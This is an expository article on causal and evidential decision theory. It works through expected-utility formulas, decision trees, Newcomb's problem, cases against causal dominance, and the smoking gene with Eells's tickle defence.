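# Causal expected utility when later choices may not be rational: Newcomb's problem and related cases

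## How expected utility is computed and what it assumes about later choices

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices ought to fit its beliefs and desires. Its central rule is to choose the option with the greatest expected utility, which is the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probability. Causal decision theory is the version of this rule that weights each outcome by how likely the option is to bring it about.

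An option's results often depend on what the agent does next. A concert ticket, for example, is worth its price only to someone who will go to the concert. Calculations of expected utility usually assume that the agent will choose rationally when the time comes. An agent who is unsure of that must treat their own later choices as uncertain, and then it isn't obvious how to average over the possible outcomes. Philosophers have tested competing formulas on a small number of invented cases.

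### Options, states and utilities

An option is an act that the agent can choose now. A state is a way the world might be that, together with an option, fixes the outcome. The states in a problem must form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true. For each state S, the agent has a credence Cr(S), a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The credences across a partition add up to 1.

Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome, and it need not be proportional to money. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, imagines someone stranded on a cold night who needs exactly $1 for the bus. A stranger offers either a dollar or a coin toss that pays $2.02 on heads. The toss pays $1.01 on average, but if $1 is worth 100 units of utility and $2.02 is worth 102, the toss has an expected utility of only 51, compared with 100 for the dollar. The zero point and the size of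 the unit are arbitrary, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the ranking of options.

Titelbaum's example of a full decision problem is whether to carry an umbrella, for an agent with a credence of 0.3 in rain:

| | Rain (0.3) | Dry (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | −1 |
| Leave it at home | −10 | 0 |

The standard way to combine these numbers goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954, treats an act as a function that attaches a consequence to each state. The expected utility of an act A is then

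EU(A) = Σ Cr(S) · u(A, S),

where the sum runs over the states and u(A, S) is the utility of doing A when S is true. Taking the umbrella comes to 0.3 · 0 + 0.7 · (−1) = −0.7, and leaving it comes to 0.3 · (−10) + 0.7 · 0 = −3. The agent should take it, although rain is the less likely state.

One option dominates another when it has the better outcome in every state. Neither umbrella option dominates the other, since each is better in one kind of weather. Savage's formula always ranks a dominating option above the one it dominates, whatever the credences, because it multiplies larger utilities by the same weights. This ranking can be badly wrong, even though it seems sensible.

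### The student who does not study

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a plainly bad dominance argument about a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. The argument ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. It treats "pass" and "fail" as the states and reasons that studying is wasted effort in either state, so it is better not to study.

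The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns these utilities to the case: 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for not studying and passing, and −2 for not studying and failing. Suppose the student applies Savage's formula with some credence p in passing. Studying then has an expected utility of 9p − 8 and not studying has 7p − 2, so not studying has the higher expected utility by 6 − 2p, which is at least 4 for every p. This calculation is mistaken because it uses the same p for both options.

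Richard Jeffrey's remedy, which he first published in 1965, was to let the weights vary with the act. In his formula each state is weighted by its credence conditional on the act:

EU(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) · u(A, S).

Here Cr(S | A) is the credence in S and A together divided by the credence in A. If the student's credence in passing is 0.9 conditional on studying and 0.2 conditional on not studying, then the expected utility of studying is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−8) = 0.1 and that of not studying is 0.2 · 5 + 0.8 · (−2) = −0.6, so the student should study.

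Savage's formula gives the same answer if the states are that the student would pass either way, would pass only by studying, or would fail either way. Studying does not affect which of these is true. Credences of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 in these states match the figures above, and the sums are again 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. The states "pass" and "fail" were unsuitable because they depend on whether the student studies, and Savage's formula needs states that do not depend on the acts.

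The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains a drawback of requiring states that are independent of the acts. Savage wanted to infer an agent's beliefs from the agent's preferences, but his axioms are plausible only for a table with such states, and drawing up that table requires already knowing something about what the agent believes. Jeffrey's formula does not require independent states, so the agent can describe the problem in whatever terms come naturally. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, the original aim of Jeffrey's system was to handle states that depend on acts while avoiding causal concepts.

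"Independent" can mean two things here, however. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if the agent's credence in the state is the same on the supposition of the act as without it, and causally independent if the act has no influence on whether the state is true. The student's original states are independent of studying in neither sense, because studying helps to cause passing and is therefore evidence of it. This is why Savage's formula with the repaired states agrees with Jeffrey's formula with the original ones.

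### Decision trees and folding back

A decision tree represents a problem in which the agent chooses more than once. Each choice point is a node, the options there are branches, and some branches lead to further nodes. The usual way to solve a tree, called folding back, starts from the end. At each of the last choice points, one finds the best option and replaces the choice with that option's value. One then does the same at the preceding choice points, until only the first choice is left.

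Suppose buying a concert ticket lowers an agent's utility by 2 and attending the concert raises it by 10. The agent first decides whether to buy the ticket and, after buying it, decides on the night whether to go. Going leaves the agent with 10 − 2 = 8, and staying at home leaves −2. Going is the better option on the night, so folding back gives that node a value of 8, and buying is therefore worth 8. Not buying is worth 0, so the agent should buy.

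Suppose the agent knows from long experience that they seldom leave the house in the evening. They would enjoy the concert just as much, and on the night it would still be irrational to stay in, but their credence that they would go, given a ticket, is 0.1. Buying is then worth 0.1 · 8 + 0.9 · (−2) = −1, so the agent should keep the money. Buying is worth more than 0 only if the credence in going is above 0.2. The two calculations differ only in the probability of going, which folding back sets to 1 because going is the better option on the night.

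Savage instead treated a sequence of decisions as a single choice of a plan. In his main example, a husband takes over making an omelet after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. A reader might object that a spoiled omelet leads to a further decision about breakfast. Savage answered that the list of acts should be extended to include "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" and other acts of that form. In the ticket example, this method gives three plans: buy and go (8), buy and stay in (−2), and not buy (0). The first is the best.

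The weakness of that answer is that the agent cannot carry out the first plan at the box office, but can only buy the ticket there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory, a common view is that the rule of maximizing expected utility applies only to options under the agent's direct control, meaning those the agent can adopt at will and at once. A sequence of choices is not under direct control, since the agent completes it only by making each choice when its time comes. If this view is right, the ticket-buyer has to predict whether they will go to the concert, because they cannot choose that now.

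The story of Ulysses and the sirens illustrates the same point with a later choice that is certain. Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens unbound and then sail home, but he foresees that once he hears them he will stay on their island for good. A naive Ulysses counts this as an available plan, chooses it as the best, and never gets home. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, a sophisticated Ulysses treats his later choice as one of the states, assigns a probability of 1 to staying with the sirens, and has himself tied to the mast. The ticket-buyer who assigns a probability of 0.1 to going to the concert reasons the same way.

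Some theorists defend a third policy, resolute choice, on which the agent sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. The entry's objection is that an agent who really prefers something else when the moment comes, all things considered, cannot intelligibly choose against that preference. If the agent also values keeping to plans, that value belongs in the utilities of the outcomes. Some people may be resolute enough that the dispute doesn't matter to them, but the agent with the ticket knows they are not that resolute.

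The sirens change what Ulysses wants, whereas the ticket-buyer's wants stay the same throughout and the lapse is a failure to act on them. Many ordinary temptations also change what people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever a chance to save comes near, prefers to spend the money on one more indulgence. People give extra weight to rewards that are close at hand, so their preferences can reverse as a small reward approaches. Someone whose preferences have reversed may be choosing rationally by the preferences of the moment. In both kinds of case the present plan is a poor guide to what will happen, but only the ticket-buyer's lapse contradicts the assumption that the agent will choose rationally.

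### Two forms of the assumption

An agent who evaluates an option assumes rational future choice if they are certain that, at every later choice point, they will take an option that is rational for them at that point.

An agent can be certain that they will choose rationally later without being certain which option they will take. A tie between two best options doesn't affect folding back, since both give the earlier node the same value. Options that cannot be ranked at all cause more trouble. The dynamic choice entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are values too different to weigh against each other. Then Abraham may rationally set out, and may also rationally turn back at the foot of the mountain. Yet turning back there is worse than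 never having left, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son. Even if Abraham were sure of his own rationality, he could not tell before leaving whether he would turn back.

The assumption that the agent will choose rationally can concern either later choices in a sequence or the choice she is deliberating about now. Folding back relies on the first form, for example that I will choose rationally when I have the ticket and the evening comes. The second form also concerns a future choice, even if it is only a moment away, because the agent has not chosen until deliberation ends. She may or may not be certain that she will make that choice rationally.

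Writers on decision theory seldom mention the form about the present choice, but Weirich (1986) does in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*. He assumes that thought takes no time and that the agent knows every truth that reasoning alone can establish. He adds that he does not assume the agent knows what they will choose, or knows that they will choose rationally.

There is a good reason to leave out those two suppositions. An agent with the powers that Weirich grants can work out which option is rational. If exactly one is, and the agent is also certain of choosing rationally, then the agent is certain of choosing that option and has credence 0 in every other. But Cr(S | A) is a fraction with Cr(A) in the denominator, so applying Jeffrey's formula to a rejected option would mean dividing by zero. The rejected options therefore have no expected utility to compare with that of the best one, and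 Jeffrey's theory leaves propositions with credence 0 out of the preference ordering. To compare all the options, the agent must have some credence, however small, in choosing each of them, including the irrational ones.

Isaac Levi went further, arguing that an agent who is deliberating has no credences about which act they will perform, because deliberation crowds out prediction, and that any theory that needs such credences is mistaken. James Joyce replied that agents may have credences about anything, including their own acts. He rejected only the method of measuring these credences by the bets an agent is willing to take, because a bet on one's own act can change how likely one is to perform it. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, took it as normal for the probabilities of acts to shift during deliberation, until the act chosen has a probability near 1. Even if Levi's objection is sound, it applies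 only to the act under deliberation, so the ticket-buyer can still forecast what they will do on the night of the concert. Whether a person may excuse a choice today by forecasting a bad one tomorrow is a separate dispute, which centres on the case of an unreliable reviewer.

### Evidence or influence

Once a choice is an uncertain event, it can be correlated with other things without either causing the other. For example, if a coin has an unknown bias, a toss that lands heads is evidence that the next toss will too, but does not affect how it lands.

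The ticket example shows how this affects expected utility. Let the agent's credence that they would go if they had a ticket be 0.1, as before. Suppose they also believe that ticket buyers are mostly energetic people who do go out in the evening, and that buying a ticket makes nobody more energetic. Buying would then be a sign that the agent is more energetic than they thought, so their credence in going, conditional on buying, might be 0.4. On Jeffrey's formula, buying has a value of 0.4 · 10 − 2 = 2 and is the better choice. A formula that counts only what a ticket would lead to, given how energetic the agent already is, keeps the weight at 0.1 and values buying at 0.1 · 10 − 2 = −1.

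For the student, evidence and influence went together, so the weights could measure either. Here they differ, and they differ far more in Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the agent's choice and fixed the payoffs in advance. When an agent's own choice is among the uncertain events, should the probability of a state "if I do A" be the agent's credence in the state conditional on A, or a measure of how far A would bring the state about?

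## Newcomb's problem: evidence against causal influence

In Newcomb's problem, an agent chooses between one box and two after someone else has predicted the choice and filled the boxes accordingly. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The agent's choice is strong evidence about what one of the boxes contains but has no influence on it.

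### The boxes and the two calculations

A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor who is nearly always right forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing, and left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The agent knows all of this. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, the payoffs are:

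| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Jeffrey's formula, with its conditional credences, gives an option's evidential expected utility, written V. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. Then

V(one box) = 0.99 · 1,000,000 + 0.01 · 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 · 1,001,000 + 0.99 · 1,000 = 11,000.

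One-boxing has the higher V even if the predictor is much less accurate than this. If the accuracy is R, one-boxing has a V of 1,000,000R and two-boxing has a V of 1,001,000(1 − R) + 1,000R, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R. One-boxing therefore has the higher V when R is above 0.5005. This threshold is only slightly better than a coin toss because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

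Causal expected utility, written U, uses the same weights for both options, because neither option affects what is in the opaque box. Let p be the agent's credence that the million is there. Then

U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000.

Two-boxing is ahead by exactly 1,000 for every value of p, as Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, also prove.

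The value of p depends on what the agent expects to do. If the agent is sure they will one-box, p is 0.99, and U is 990,000 for taking one box and 991,000 for taking both. If they are sure they will two-box, p is 0.01, and the figures are 10,000 and 11,000. The agent's forecast changes both figures by the same amount, so in this problem two-boxing has the higher U whether or not the agent expects to choose rationally.

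Two-boxing dominates one-boxing in the table above, but Schmidtz and Wright (2008) show in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that the dominance disappears if the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing then pays 1,000,000 in the first state and 0 in the second, while two-boxing pays 1,000 and 1,001,000. Savage requires the states to be independent of the choice, and each table meets this requirement in only one sense. The forecast is causally but not probabilistically independent of the choice. Whether the predictor is right is probabilistically independent of the choice, since the accuracy is 99% either way, but it depends causally on the choice, because the forecast already exists and the choice settles whether it was right. Savage's formula recommends two-boxing with the first pair of states and one-boxing with the second.

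Nozick used a case about inheritance to argue that causal independence is the kind that matters. A man knows that his father was either S, who died of a painful genetic disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, or T, who did not carry the gene. Anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a tendency to be scholarly. The man would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a professional baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball to avoid this evidence, since the choice cannot change who his father was.

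Nozick retold this case in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a *Scientific American* column in which Martin Gardner published Nozick's comments on readers' letters. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the problem, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Nozick conceded that a clear case doesn't settle a difficult one that resembles it. Whoever offers the comparison must also explain why the difficult case is less clear, without appealing to anything that might justify a different decision. Professional philosophers were more likely to choose both boxes than one, by 39.0% to 31.2% in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

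### What would happen if

Robert Stalnaker proposed the first causal formula in a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis. It replaces Jeffrey's Cr(S | A) with the agent's credence in a conditional statement:

U(A) = Σ Cr(A □→ S) · u(A, S).

"A □→ S" means "if the agent were to do A, S would hold". On Stalnaker's account, this is true when S holds in the nearest possible world in which the agent does A, meaning the one most like the actual world.

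This formula agrees with Jeffrey's for the student deciding whether to study, because both use the same two weights. The credence in "if I studied, I would pass" is 0.9, the sum of the credences in passing either way (0.2) and passing only by studying (0.7). The credence in "if I did not study, I would pass" is 0.2.

The two formulas give different results in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the million is in the opaque box. Because the choice does not affect the money, the million is there both in the nearest world where the agent one-boxes and in the nearest world where the agent two-boxes. The agent therefore has the same credence, p, in "if I took one box, the million would be there" and in "if I took both, the million would be there", so the causal formula gives two-boxing an advantage of 1,000.

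Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed Stalnaker's proposal and made it public. They start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if they performed each act. They interpret V as an act's news value, or how good a sign it would be to learn that one had done it, and U as the act's efficacy in getting what the agent wants. Learning that one has taken only the opaque box is excellent news, because the million is then very probably inside. But taking only that box is an ineffective way to get money, since it leaves $1,000 behind and adds nothing to the opaque box.

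In the same letter (published as Stalnaker 1980), Stalnaker pointed out that someone who has just taken both boxes should bet against getting the million. If they had taken only one, they should have bet on getting it. But this gives them no reason to wish they had chosen differently, because a different choice would have changed the fair betting odds but not whether the million was in the box.

The formula depends on a particular reading of the conditionals, and *Two-boxing is irrational* presents an objection to it. An agent who has not yet decided thinks it very likely that they will get only $1,000 if they take both boxes. They therefore seem to have good reason to say "if I were to two-box, I would get only $1,000", and no reason to say that they would get $1,001,000. They can then conclude that they would get more by one-boxing, while knowing that if they do, they will forgo $1,000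 that they could have taken.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) distinguishes ordinary conditionals, which hold the past fixed, from "back-tracking" ones, which reason from the supposed act to a different past. An example of back-tracking is "if I were to two-box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so the box would be empty." Lewis is persuaded only by the ordinary kind. English allows both readings, so usage cannot settle which one belongs in the formula. The ordinary reading has to be justified by the prior claim that a choice should be judged by its effects.

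Stalnaker's formula also assumes a definite answer to what would happen if the agent did each act, which is hard to defend when the outcome depends on a coin toss. Later causal formulas don't make this assumption, and they give the same answer as his in Newcomb's problem.

### Why one-boxers end up richer

Lewis's title comes from the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", which one-boxers aim at two-boxers. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers receive $990,000 on average and two-boxers receive $11,000. Both groups know this in advance. If the purpose of rational choice is to get what one wants, a theory whose followers predictably get so much less seems to have failed.

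Causal decision theorists often reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, so it is no surprise that irrational people do well. Spencer and Wells explain the difference in wealth more precisely. One-boxers nearly always choose in a room that contains $1,001,000, where both options are worth at least $1,000,000. Two-boxers nearly always choose in a room that contains $1,000, where neither option is worth more than that. In either kind of room, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. One-boxers are richer because of the rooms they were in, which their choice did not cause.

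A one-boxer can answer that this is the wrong comparison. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) works through the dispute in a dialogue between Chloe, a two-boxer, and Erica, a one-boxer. Erica accepts that a difference in riches proves nothing when two people had different evidence. But she says that she and Chloe had the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires, and Chloe ended up with only $1,000. Chloe protests that she was unlucky and might have ended up with $1,001,000, and asks whether that would have shown that Erica was irrational. Erica replies that they shouldn't be considering the amount Chloe happened to make.

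The taunt must therefore rely on averages, and the two sides disagree about which averages matter. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to *Scientific American*, had already objected that one-boxers should compare the alternatives open to one person rather than the average payoffs of two groups of people. Nozick replied that this does not answer the original question, because one still needs a probability for each of that person's payoffs.

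In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) suggests thinking of the dispute as a choice between two experiments. The first tests acts. It holds fixed everything the act doesn't influence, including the prediction, so everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they would have by taking one. The second tests decision theories. It varies the theory people use and lets the predictor respond, and people whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get the million.

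One-boxers' wealth is good evidence that it pays to be a one-boxer when the predictor comes. A causal decision theorist can accept this, and can even recommend acquiring a disposition to one-box beforehand, while denying that one-boxing is the better act once the contents of the boxes are fixed. Greene doesn't think that one-boxers' wealth vindicates evidential decision theory, because its followers also tend to end up poor if they can see into both boxes before choosing.

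Some philosophers find one-boxing obviously right when the predictor is certain to be correct, since the choice then seems to be between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this oversimplifies, because an agent who one-boxes is certain to get the million but would still have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes. On this view, perfect accuracy makes the choice better evidence of what the boxes contain but gives it no influence over the contents. The reply will satisfy only those who already think that influence is what matters, because an agent who trusts such a predictor gives no credence to getting $1,001,000.

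### Cases against causal dominance

The usual argument for two-boxing relies on a principle of causal dominance, according to which it is never rational to choose a causally dominated option. One option causally dominates another if it has the better outcome in each of a set of states that the agent knows they cannot influence. The principle doesn't imply that the student should stop studying, because the student can influence whether they pass.

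Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, but they think this principle is false. In one of their counterexamples, a firefighter has calculated the causal expected utility of entering a burning building through each of three doors, but has lost her notes. She remembers that the middle door had a value of 9, and that one of the other doors had a value of 10 and the other 0. She can't remember which was which, and she has no time to recalculate. The middle door is the rational choice, even if the right-hand door causally dominates the other two, because she is in no position to know that it does.

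A defender of the principle could limit it to agents who can see at once which options dominate which, so Spencer and Wells offer another case in which the agent reasons perfectly. The agent presses a white or a black button, using either hand, and receives the contents of the box of the same colour. One box contains $100 and the other is empty. A predictor who wants to frustrate the agent has put the money in the box he expected the agent not to choose. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and only 50% reliable about left-handed ones.

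Pressing either button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left, wherever the money is. But a right-handed press wins on average only 0.1 · 100 + 5 = $15, while a left-handed press wins 0.5 · 100 = $50. Spencer and Wells judge that the agent should use the left hand, and so should choose a causally dominated option. The reply about rich and poor rooms does not apply here, because everyone chooses in a room with exactly $105 available.

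Spencer and Wells argue that this verdict does not support one-boxing, even though one-boxing is also causally dominated and also pays better on average, because the agents in the two problems differ in what they can know. Someone about to press the white button with the right hand should expect the money to be in the black box, which makes a right-handed press of the black button look better. The reverse happens if they switch to black. An agent who expects to use the left hand can always gain $5 by using the right, so no option has the highest U once the agent expects to choose it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who has settled on two-boxing can still see that two-boxing has the highest U.

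Their replacement argument for two-boxing uses the actual value of each option instead of expected utility or the dominance principle. An option's actual value is the value of the outcome that would in fact result from choosing it. The first premise is that if an agent can know that one option has a higher actual value than any other, and could still know this on the supposition that they choose it, then they are rationally required to choose it. The second premise is that an agent in Newcomb's problem can know this about two-boxing. The agent doesn't know whether the two boxes together are worth $1,000 or $1,001,000, but knows that they are worth more than the opaque box alone.

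To resist this argument, a one-boxer has to deny that the objectively best option is the one with the highest actual value. Arif Ahmed, a prominent one-boxer, suggested to Spencer and Wells that it is instead the option with the highest value the agent would expect if they knew every fact about which their choice gives no evidence. The choice does give evidence about the contents of the opaque box, so those contents are not among these facts, and one-boxing can still be objectively best.

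Spencer and Wells test this suggestion on a case in which the agent can take box A, box B, or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in whichever box he expected the agent to leave, or $50 in each if he expected the agent to take the envelope. Suppose that box A contains the $100. Taking box A then seems objectively best, but Ahmed's substitute favours the envelope. A determined one-boxer could accept this result, but would have to say that taking $40 and leaving $100 is best given all the facts.

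### Spohn's causal argument for one box

Wolfgang Spohn was a committed two-boxer from 1976 until he changed his mind. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theory itself recommends taking one box. He had come to find the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality "self-pitying".

His argument uses causal graphs, diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. The prediction and the act are strongly correlated, but neither causes the other, so they must have a common cause. The philosopher Ellery Eells had earlier left this cause unspecified and supposed that it affects the act only through the agent's beliefs, desires and intention. If so, an agent who knows their own state of mind learns nothing more about the prediction from the act, and should take both boxes.

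Spohn proposes instead that the common cause is the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires that produce an intention. The graph then has one arrow from the decision to the act and another from the decision to the prediction. Deciding on one box makes it likely that the predictor put the million in, by ordinary causation forwards in time. If the decision produces the matching prediction 99% of the time, deciding on one box is worth 990,000 and deciding on both is worth 11,000. V gives the same numbers, but the weights now measure the influence of the decision.

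The argument is easier to accept in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day that would make them sick for a few hours. If a brain scanner detects the intention, the agent gets the money whether or not they later drink. An agent who puts off the decision until noon has no reason to drink, because the scanner has already given its result. But if they really decide before midnight to drink, that decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Since $10,000 is worth more than a few hours of health, Spohn concludes that the rational agent decides to drink, and at noon drinks without reconsidering.

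Kavka's agent knows about the offer before the scan, while the agent in Newcomb's problem may learn about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn answers that people can be committed to something they haven't thought about, just as they believed there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked. On his view, a rational person was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

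The statistician Radford Neal objects in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that people can reconsider a view they have long held and reach a quite different conclusion. If the agent can still do this in front of the boxes, the decision that matters comes after the prediction and cannot have caused it. Spohn's argument works for an agent who can no longer reconsider by the time of the prediction, but that agent has nothing left to decide.

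### A predictor without special powers

Neal argues that real people could face Newcomb's problem, disagreeing with Ahmed, who has called it a "science-fictional situation" that no real person will ever face. Neal's reason is that one-boxing has the higher V whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, and ordinary statistics could probably exceed that. Groups of people differ on average in most things, so they very likely differ in how often they one-box. A predictor could sort people by education, height or place of birth and predict each person's choice from how others in the same group have chosen.

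In one of Neal's examples, 80% of the population belong to a group in which 5% would one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% would. If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each group, he is right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. He can be equally accurate about both, at 77.0%, if he forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. At that accuracy, V is 770,000 for taking one box and 231,000 for taking both, so V and U still conflict.

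People's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money, so finding out how often each group one-boxes would take some deceit. Neal imagines an unscrupulous predictor who convinces a large sample of people that his forecasts are already reliable, then watches what they choose.

The conflict also depends on what the agent doesn't know. Suppose an agent in the larger group knows the predictor's rule and which group they belong to. Whatever they choose, their credence that the million is there is 0.139, so V is 139,000 for one box and 140,000 for both. Two-boxing then has the higher V as well as the higher U. Neal therefore requires that nothing the agent knows, apart from the choice itself, should change how likely they think it is that the prediction is right. He argues that taking both boxes is rational where this condition holds, and that the realistic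 details make this easier to see.

In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% of them took one box. Neal finds that this experiment did not meet his conditions, because no such program existed, the stakes were around a dollar, and the participants spent little time deliberating.

If the predictor is almost never wrong, however, Neal concludes that causal decision theory also recommends one-boxing. He argues that a predictor could be this accurate only by simulating the agent's thoughts in detail. If a mind consists in how it functions, the simulation would be conscious, and the agent could not tell whether they were the original or the simulation. A simulated agent's choice influences what the predictor puts in the opaque box, so an agent who might be the simulation has a causal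 reason to take only that box.

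## The smoking gene: an agent who is not sure of choosing rationally

In the smoking gene case, a gene gives people a taste for smoking and also tends to give them cancer. Smoking itself does no harm, so it is a sign of cancer but not a cause, much as one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is a sign of the million. In reality, smoking does cause cancer. According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, tobacco companies promoted the gene story in the 1950s to explain away the high cancer rates among smokers. *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) calls the case "Fisher's smoking gene problem", after the statistician R. A. Fisher.

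The gene has to work through something in the agent, such as a craving, which she may be able to notice before she chooses. Whether her choice is then further evidence of the gene depends on how far she trusts herself to choose rationally.

### What the two formulas recommend

Suppose the agent's credence that she has the gene is 0.2. It is 0.5 conditional on smoking and 0.1 conditional on abstaining. The probability of cancer is 0.9 with the gene and 0.1 without it, whether or not she smokes. The pleasure of smoking is worth 10 and cancer is worth −100. Her credence in getting cancer is 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.5 conditional on smoking, and 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18 conditional on abstaining. Evidential expected utility uses these conditional figures:

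V(smoke) = 10 − 0.5 · 100 = −40

V(abstain) = −0.18 · 100 = −18.

Causal expected utility uses the same credence in cancer for both options, which is 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.26:

U(smoke) = 10 − 0.26 · 100 = −16

U(abstain) = −0.26 · 100 = −26.

Abstaining has the higher V, and smoking has the higher U. The tobacco companies assumed that people who believed in the gene would go on smoking, but a believer who maximizes V should stop, just as if smoking caused cancer.

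How far V favours abstaining depends on the gap between two credences, Cr(gene | smoke) and Cr(gene | abstain). Having the gene raises the probability of cancer by 0.8, which costs 80 units of utility, so

V(smoke) − V(abstain) = 10 − 80 · gap.

The gap is 0.4 at the start, so the V of smoking is 22 lower than the V of not smoking. If the gap fell below 0.125, smoking would have the higher V as well as the higher U.

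### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells agreed that smoking is rational in this case, but argued that V recommends it too. His argument, known as the tickle defence, is that a rational agent's two credences would be equal by the time she chose.

In a group of 1,000 people who fit the figures above, 125 of the 250 smokers carry the gene, as do 75 of the 750 abstainers. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 feel a craving, that all the smokers come from this group, and that the gene makes no difference to who gives in to the craving. Then half of those with a craving carry the gene, whether they smoke (125 of 250) or abstain (25 of 50). An agent who notices a craving should raise her credence in the gene to 0.5 at once, and whether she then gives in or resists is no further evidence about the gene. V and U are now both −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining.

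The craving here screens off the act from the gene, which means that once the agent knows about the craving, the act adds no evidence about the gene. In symbols, T screens off smoking from the gene if

Cr(gene | smoke & T) = Cr(gene | T).

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name "tickle defence" with the example of an agent in Newcomb's problem who feels a tickle in a little finger whenever the million is in the box. Not every hidden cause produces such a feeling, so Eells relied on a "metatickle", a proposition that describes the agent's beliefs and desires, and argued that a sophisticated agent always has one.

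His argument starts from an assumption about how the gene works. It can lead a rational person to smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking the best option, and the agent believes this. In particular, as Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, notes, Eells ruled out that the gene might change the rule by which she decides. Let T now be the metatickle. With her beliefs and desires fixed, the gene makes no further difference to what she does:

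Cr(smoke | gene & T) = Cr(smoke | no gene & T).

She knows her own beliefs and desires, so her credence in T is 1 and T can drop out of the formula:

Cr(smoke | gene) = Cr(smoke | no gene).

If smoking is probabilistically independent of the gene, the gene is also independent of smoking:

Cr(gene | smoke) = Cr(gene | abstain).

The gap is zero, and smoking scores 10 higher on both formulas. The same reasoning leads an agent who maximizes V to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

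Eells's agent cannot be certain of choosing rationally, because V would then be undefined for the option she was sure to reject. She must slightly doubt that she will do what she has most reason to do, and whatever might make her fail must have nothing to do with the gene. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, mentions being hit by a truck as one thing that could stop someone from carrying out a decision. Such an accident does not undermine the defence, because carriers and non-carriers of the gene are equally likely to have one.

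### When the act might be a lapse

The defence fails if the gene also affects how people respond to the craving. The table compares the population just described with another that has the same numbers of smokers and abstainers.

| Group | People | Carriers, if the gene works only through the craving | Carriers, if the gene also affects who gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, smoke | 250 | 125 | 125 |
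| Craving, abstain | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| No craving, abstain | 700 | 50 | 70 |

With the figures in the last column, an agent who feels the craving has a credence of 130/300, or about 0.43, that she has the gene. Although she knows all about her craving, this credence is still 0.5 conditional on smoking and 0.1 conditional on abstaining, so V is again −40 for smoking and −18 for abstaining. U is about −35 for smoking and −45 for abstaining. She could not tell from the overall statistics which of the two populations she belongs to, because in both, half the smokers and a tenth of the abstainers carry the gene.

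Since smoking is harmless and she would enjoy it, a causal decision theorist will regard abstaining as the lapse. In the last column, 45 of the 170 non-carriers with a craving abstain, compared with 5 of the 130 carriers. Because non-carriers are more prone to this lapse, abstaining is good news, and so it has the higher V.

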